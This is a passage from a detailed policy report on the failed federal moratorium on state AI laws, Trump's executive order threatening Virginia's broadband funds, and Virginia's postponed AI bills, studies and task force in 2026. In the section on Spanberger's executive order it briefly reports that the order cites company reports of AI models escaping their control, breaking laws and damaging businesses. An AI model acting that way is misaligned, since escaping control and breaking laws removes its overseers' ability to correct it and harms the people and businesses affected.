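At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It would have cut the pause to five years and let states enforce general laws on matters such as children's online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or image. It also corrected the House's drafting, so that a general law no longer had to make AI easier to deploy. But even a general law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The amendment did not define that phrase, so companies could have used it to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. A law like Colorado's would not have been exempt, because it applied specifically to AI.

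Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June. She said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the deal "terrific" and that it would have passed easily. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China's government and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, but did not mention the 17 Republican governors.

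Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested removing the whole provision by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

Fewer senators opposed a moratorium than the result suggests. Cruz and Moreno voted to remove it, although Cruz had championed it and Moreno had argued for a single national rule. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters had little to gain from defending a losing provision. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50 and the House accepted it 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy. Trump signed it on 4 July.

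### The second attempt

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often try to attach unrelated measures to it. The Byrd rule does not apply to that bill, but supporters would have needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

Trump backed putting a moratorium on state AI laws in the defence bill. Sanders opposed it, as did two Republicans in Congress, Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene. On 26 November Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, and other members wrote to the leaders of both parties. Their letter, Matsui (2025), opposed both the moratorium and a proposed executive order on the same subject. The leaders left the moratorium out of the bill, and Trump went ahead with the order.

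### What the executive order could do

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department later joined xAI's case against Colorado. The order also required the Commerce Department to review state laws and identify those it considered unconstitutional or in conflict with federal rules, according to Cardinal News. The review was to include laws that required AI models to alter "truthful outputs", a concern that resembled xAI's later complaint about Colorado's act.

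The order also called for proposals for a federal law, which was not to override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposals, so a state that passed a child safety law could not rely on them to protect its broadband money.

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress has to pass that law or give an agency the power to make rules that have the same effect. The president can direct federal officials but not a state's attorney general. If the task force thinks a state law is unconstitutional, it has to persuade a judge, and the state can keep enforcing the law until a court blocks it.

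The threat to withhold funds can pressure states without a court ruling. The order directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allowed. These funds are what remains after a state has paid for its internet connections. Virginia had more than $800 million at stake, which it could use for work such as bringing mobile service to areas without coverage.

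Even a small risk of losing the money can deter legislators. A 5% chance of losing $800 million is an expected loss of $40 million, far more than Virginia expected to spend each year enforcing HB 2094. The vague word "onerous" also makes the threat more effective, because legislators cannot be sure which bills would put the money at risk. In early 2026, Virginia's legislators postponed several AI bills, partly to protect this money.

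The threat may not survive a legal challenge. When Congress created BEAD in 2021, it did not require states to give up their AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate removed a provision that would have added such a condition. A state could argue that the president cannot impose a condition that Congress declined to enact. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who helped draft the BEAD provisions, called the threat a "gross overreach of federal power". But a state would have to pass its AI law first, then sue and wait for a ruling while its broadband projects were short of money.

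### Preemption in 2026

By late April 2026 the White House had released its recommendations for a national law to replace what it called "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". Warner told Cardinal News that the recommendations lacked "significant substance". Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, had co-sponsored a privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, that would require businesses to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions. HB 2094 included a similar requirement.

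On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state laws for three years. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

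This draft was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would probably leave Colorado's rules for employers and lenders in place, because they govern the use of AI in decisions. The duties Colorado places on developers would be at greater risk of preemption.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill answers part of the objection to the 2025 moratorium because it would replace state rules with federal ones. But blocking unsafe models would not help a job applicant wrongly rejected by a ranking program. If the override covered every state AI law, she could lose Colorado's rights to an explanation and an appeal and get no federal equivalent.

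Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By early December, Congress had not passed a law broadly preempting state AI laws.

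## Did Virginia return to AI regulation after Youngkin left office?

Democrats won Virginia's governorship in November 2025 and added to their majority in the House of Delegates. Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin as governor on 17 January 2026. Her party could pass an AI law without facing a Republican veto, but it did not revive HB 2094. In the 2026 session the legislature rejected or postponed most bills on private companies' use of AI. By autumn the legislature's leaders were promising to regulate AI in 2027, but their most developed plans concerned chatbots.

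### The health-care version of HB 2094

On 14 November 2025, ten days after the election, HB 2094's sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, told the employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) that she planned to bring back a narrower version of the bill that applied only to health care. It would still deal with impact assessments but leave out employers, lenders and landlords.

Maldonado said federal threats to block state AI laws had forced legislators to change their approach. She was also wary of moving too fast, noting that Democrats had lost full control of the state government a few years earlier after quickly passing a lot of legislation. She was therefore cautious about letting individuals sue under AI laws, though she thought such a right might suit a law on children and chatbots. She had also worked with chambers of commerce on audit requirements that seemed too onerous, and said industry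 did not yet have enough people who could audit an AI system.

Maldonado seems never to have filed the health-care bill. Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, a list of 29 Virginia bills from the 2026 session, includes two of hers. HB 635 dealt with chatbots. HB 668, on the use of AI in mental health services, failed. *Michelle Maldonado*, a page from VPAP, a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics, shows that she did pass HB 701, on notice of adverse determinations in health insurance, such as a refusal to pay for treatment. But Legilist does not class it as an AI bill.

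### Hayes's three tests

Many of the AI bills had to get through the House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee. Its chairman, Cliff Hayes, is a Democrat with a 30-year background in technology management. He set three tests for AI bills, which VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) and Cardinal News both described:

- A bill could not conflict with the Consumer Data Protection Act, the privacy law that Virginia passed in 2021.
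- It could not add a significant cost to the state budget unless the budget provided the money.
- It could not put the state's BEAD broadband money at risk under President Trump's executive order.

HB 2094 would have had trouble passing these tests. The budget would have had to cover its enforcement costs, which legislators could have funded fairly easily. The broadband test would have been harder to pass because the bill resembled the Colorado AI Act, which the Justice Department challenged in court that April.

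Hayes said his own AI-related bills, including one to limit the resale of concert tickets, had also failed the tests. He told VPM News, "It's not always the greatest thing to be first."

### The bills held over to 2027

Maldonado's HB 635 covered companion chatbots, which hold personal or emotional conversations with their users. As introduced, the bill barred companies from offering any companion chatbot in Virginia that could take certain actions, and it required a disclaimer for users of all ages, according to VPAP's *HB635*. Maldonado wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging children to hurt themselves or other people. On 9 February Hayes's committee "continued" the bill to 2027, meaning it held the bill over to the next session without passing or rejecting it.

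Before the hearing, Maldonado thought the bill was probably safe because Trump's order made an exception for child safety. But that exception did not protect broadband money. After the committee postponed her bill, she pointed out that the White House had warned Utah, a Republican-led state, about an AI bill that also focused on child safety.

Republican Senator Tara Durant's similar bill, SB 796, covered only children's use of chatbots. It had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate. As introduced, it also let individuals sue, which HB 2094 would not have done. Hayes's committee took it up on 2 March and continued it to 2027 as well.

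The third bill, SB 586 from Democratic Senator Saddam Salim, came closest to what Maldonado had planned for health care. It would have required health insurers to disclose how they used AI to manage claims and stopped them from relying on AI alone to make decisions. It had passed the Senate, but on 23 February the committee postponed it because of the broadband money.

HB 2094 exempted insurers already under state supervision, so an insurer whose software recommended refusing to pay for a patient's scan would probably have had no new obligations to the patient. SB 586 went further in one respect, because it would have barred the insurer from refusing on the software's recommendation alone. But its main requirements, as Cardinal News described them, did not include checking whether the software turned down some groups of patients more often than others.

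### Broadband money or unready bills

VPM News put Virginia's BEAD allocation at close to $1.5 billion, while Hayes warned his committee about "over $800 million". Both figures can be right because the smaller one covers only the non-deployment funds that the order threatened. That leaves a little under $700 million for the internet connections themselves.

Legislators whose bills failed mainly blamed the threat to this money, as did Kira Allmann, chief policy analyst at the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which does research for the legislature. She said in an interview for *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026) that the order had "a dramatic chilling effect" on AI legislation. She thought most, and probably all, of the session's AI bills had failed because of concerns about the federal government. That was an exaggeration,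 since several AI bills passed.

Hayes cited the broadband money too, but he also thought many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology". He wanted the technical details settled first. "We're not in the business of passing ideas," he said. "We're passing law." His committee recommended that JCOTS study HB 635, SB 796 and SB 586. Hayes also led JCOTS, so he would have a large say in what happened next.

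On the day the committee postponed his bill, Salim told VPM News that the concerns about federal money were "real". But by late April, he told Cardinal News that legislators were moving too slowly and using the order as a "smoke screen" while various groups studied the bills. He did not believe his bills would have cost Virginia any federal money, and said the attorney general's office could have sued if they had.

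The fate of some other bills supports Salim's suspicion. The House also rejected proposals to make police disclose the AI tools they used in investigations and to require quarterly reports on how AI affected state employees. These would have regulated government bodies, so they seem unlikely to have burdened the AI industry. The Senate passed SB 586 and SB 796 despite the same federal threat.

"Smoke screen" suggests that legislators were hiding their real reasons, but Hayes stated his doubts about the drafting openly. A lawsuit would also have been slow. The governor's office took the threat seriously too, and a spokesperson told VPM News that it was working with sponsors to make sure AI bills took account of federal actions that put the broadband money at risk. The bills also had to fit Spanberger's goal of making Virginia "the top state in the nation for business". Youngkin had made a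 similar argument about jobs and investment in his veto statement. The broadband threat probably explains much of the delay to the chatbot and insurance bills, but not the whole session.

### The AI bills that passed

Lawmakers removed most of the content of the most ambitious AI bill before passing it. Hayes's HB 797 and its Senate companion, SB 384, dealt with independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI systems against safety standards. As introduced, HB 797 would have let these bodies apply for licences from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797*.

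The enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), only requires JCOTS to study the idea and places no requirements on companies. JCOTS must consider how serious the risks from AI are, whether they can be measured, what standards already exist and what a verification scheme would cost. It must examine licensing only if it recommends a scheme. Cardinal News reported that legislators had backed an AI safety advisory board under the technology agency, but that probably describes an earlier draft, because the final text creates no board.

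The bill passed by 84 votes to 14 in the House and 40 to 0 in the Senate, and Spanberger signed it in April. Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes independent verification, called it "landmark" legislation and said Virginia was the first state to advance the idea through legislation. That description was generous, since the bill only set up a study. Even the full scheme would have done little to replace HB 2094, because the scheme's standards concerned personal injury and property damage. A verification body could have approved a hiring program as safe without checking whether it marked down women for career breaks.

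JCOTS had to submit the study by 1 November 2026, but there was no sign of a published version by early December.

The legislature also passed HB 1186 and SB 394, on the use of AI in student instruction. The version of SB 394 before the House in February required the state Board of Education to write guidance for local school boards to use in writing their own AI policies. Its sponsor, Senator Stella Pekarsky, a Democrat, wanted to stop companies from buying students' data. The broadband threat had stopped her other AI bill, and she objected that legislators should not act "from a position of fear". Hayes's committee sent SB 394 to the education committee without voting on it.

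HB 580 expanded the duties of the state's consumer counsel division to include programs against AI fraud and abuse. HJ 32 ordered a study of AI policies at Virginia's colleges and universities. These measures assigned most of the work to public bodies, and none gave private employers or lenders the duties that HB 2094 would have imposed.

### The chatbot study

HB 635 and SB 796 went to JCOTS, which had two full-time staff. It published *AI Chatbots* in August 2026. Allmann's account of the research gives some support to Hayes's view that the bills needed more work.

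One problem is deciding which chatbots a law should cover. HB 635 applied to companion chatbots, but Allmann told Hendrix that people also have emotional conversations with general-purpose ones. She thought a chatbot's design and behaviour mattered more than how its maker labelled it. A law that relied on the label could fail to protect a teenager who confided in a homework assistant.

She also questioned the reminders that many chatbot bills require, often every three hours, to tell users they are talking to a machine. There is some evidence that these do little good, partly because many users already know. Allmann recalled research in which a pop-up during an emotional conversation disoriented or even distressed the user. The risk of harm appears to rise as conversations get longer, but she said researchers still needed to work out why and what would help.

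But Allmann did not think the gaps in the evidence justified waiting. She said that social media companies' voluntary promises had largely failed to prevent harm, and that a lack of public data had delayed government action. She warned that if legislators wait until the science is well established, it may be too late to intervene. *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots* (Thompson, 2026) reports that in October Virginia lawmakers approved chatbot regulation priorities focused on child safety, parental controls and mental health.

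### Spanberger's task force

On 18 September Governor Spanberger issued *Executive Order 22 (2026)*, which combined new standards for data centres with a response to the risks of AI. It created a "rapid-response" AI task force and an AI policy planning unit to support it. The order is much more critical of the industry than her office's comments in February were. In it, Spanberger accuses the federal government of allowing AI companies to "rush forward" and argues that states must do more in the absence of federal leadership.

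The order's reasons for the task force include job losses, the use of personal data without permission and attempts by foreign actors to build biological weapons. It also cites companies' own reports that AI models had escaped their control, broken laws and damaged other businesses. It does not list discrimination by hiring or lending software as a reason. Recent incidents and the lack of federal action seem to have changed Spanberger's approach more than any second thoughts about HB 2094 did.

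A governor's order can direct state agencies, but only a law could create the kind of duties for private businesses that HB 2094 would have imposed. Spanberger also pressed Congress for AI guardrails that month, Henrico Citizen reported in *Spanberger presses Congress for AI guardrails as states forge ahead*.

### The watchdog's report and the 2027 session

On 13 October the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's watchdog, reported on AI in Virginia. Its assignment covered the state government's use of AI, laws in other states, and areas outside government that might need state regulation (JLARC, 2026).

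JLARC concluded that the state was "falling short" in preparing for AI, with unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risks (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). It also saw opportunities to use AI, such as reducing errors in administering food assistance (Scott, 2026, *JLARC*). Nearly three years after Youngkin's executive order on AI standards, the state still had no clear system for its own AI use, although Spanberger had been governor for the last nine months of that period.

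The commission also called for more expertise to oversee the government's AI and to write AI laws, according to Dickens (2026), in *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*. Several lawmakers from Southwest Virginia told Dickens they expected the legislature to act on AI in 2027. Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, reported that Hayes went further and said Virginia will regulate AI that year. With the chatbot study finished, he has less reason to call those bills premature. But if the federal government still threatens the broadband money in January, he will have to drop his third test or find bills that can pass it.

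Legislators can start with the bills held over from 2026. By early December there was no sign of a new bill to revive HB 2094's duties on high-risk AI systems. The chatbot bills could protect children, and Salim's bill could help patients whose insurers use AI. But none of the three would require an employer to tell a rejected applicant that software had ranked her, or to check whether the software ranked women unfairly.
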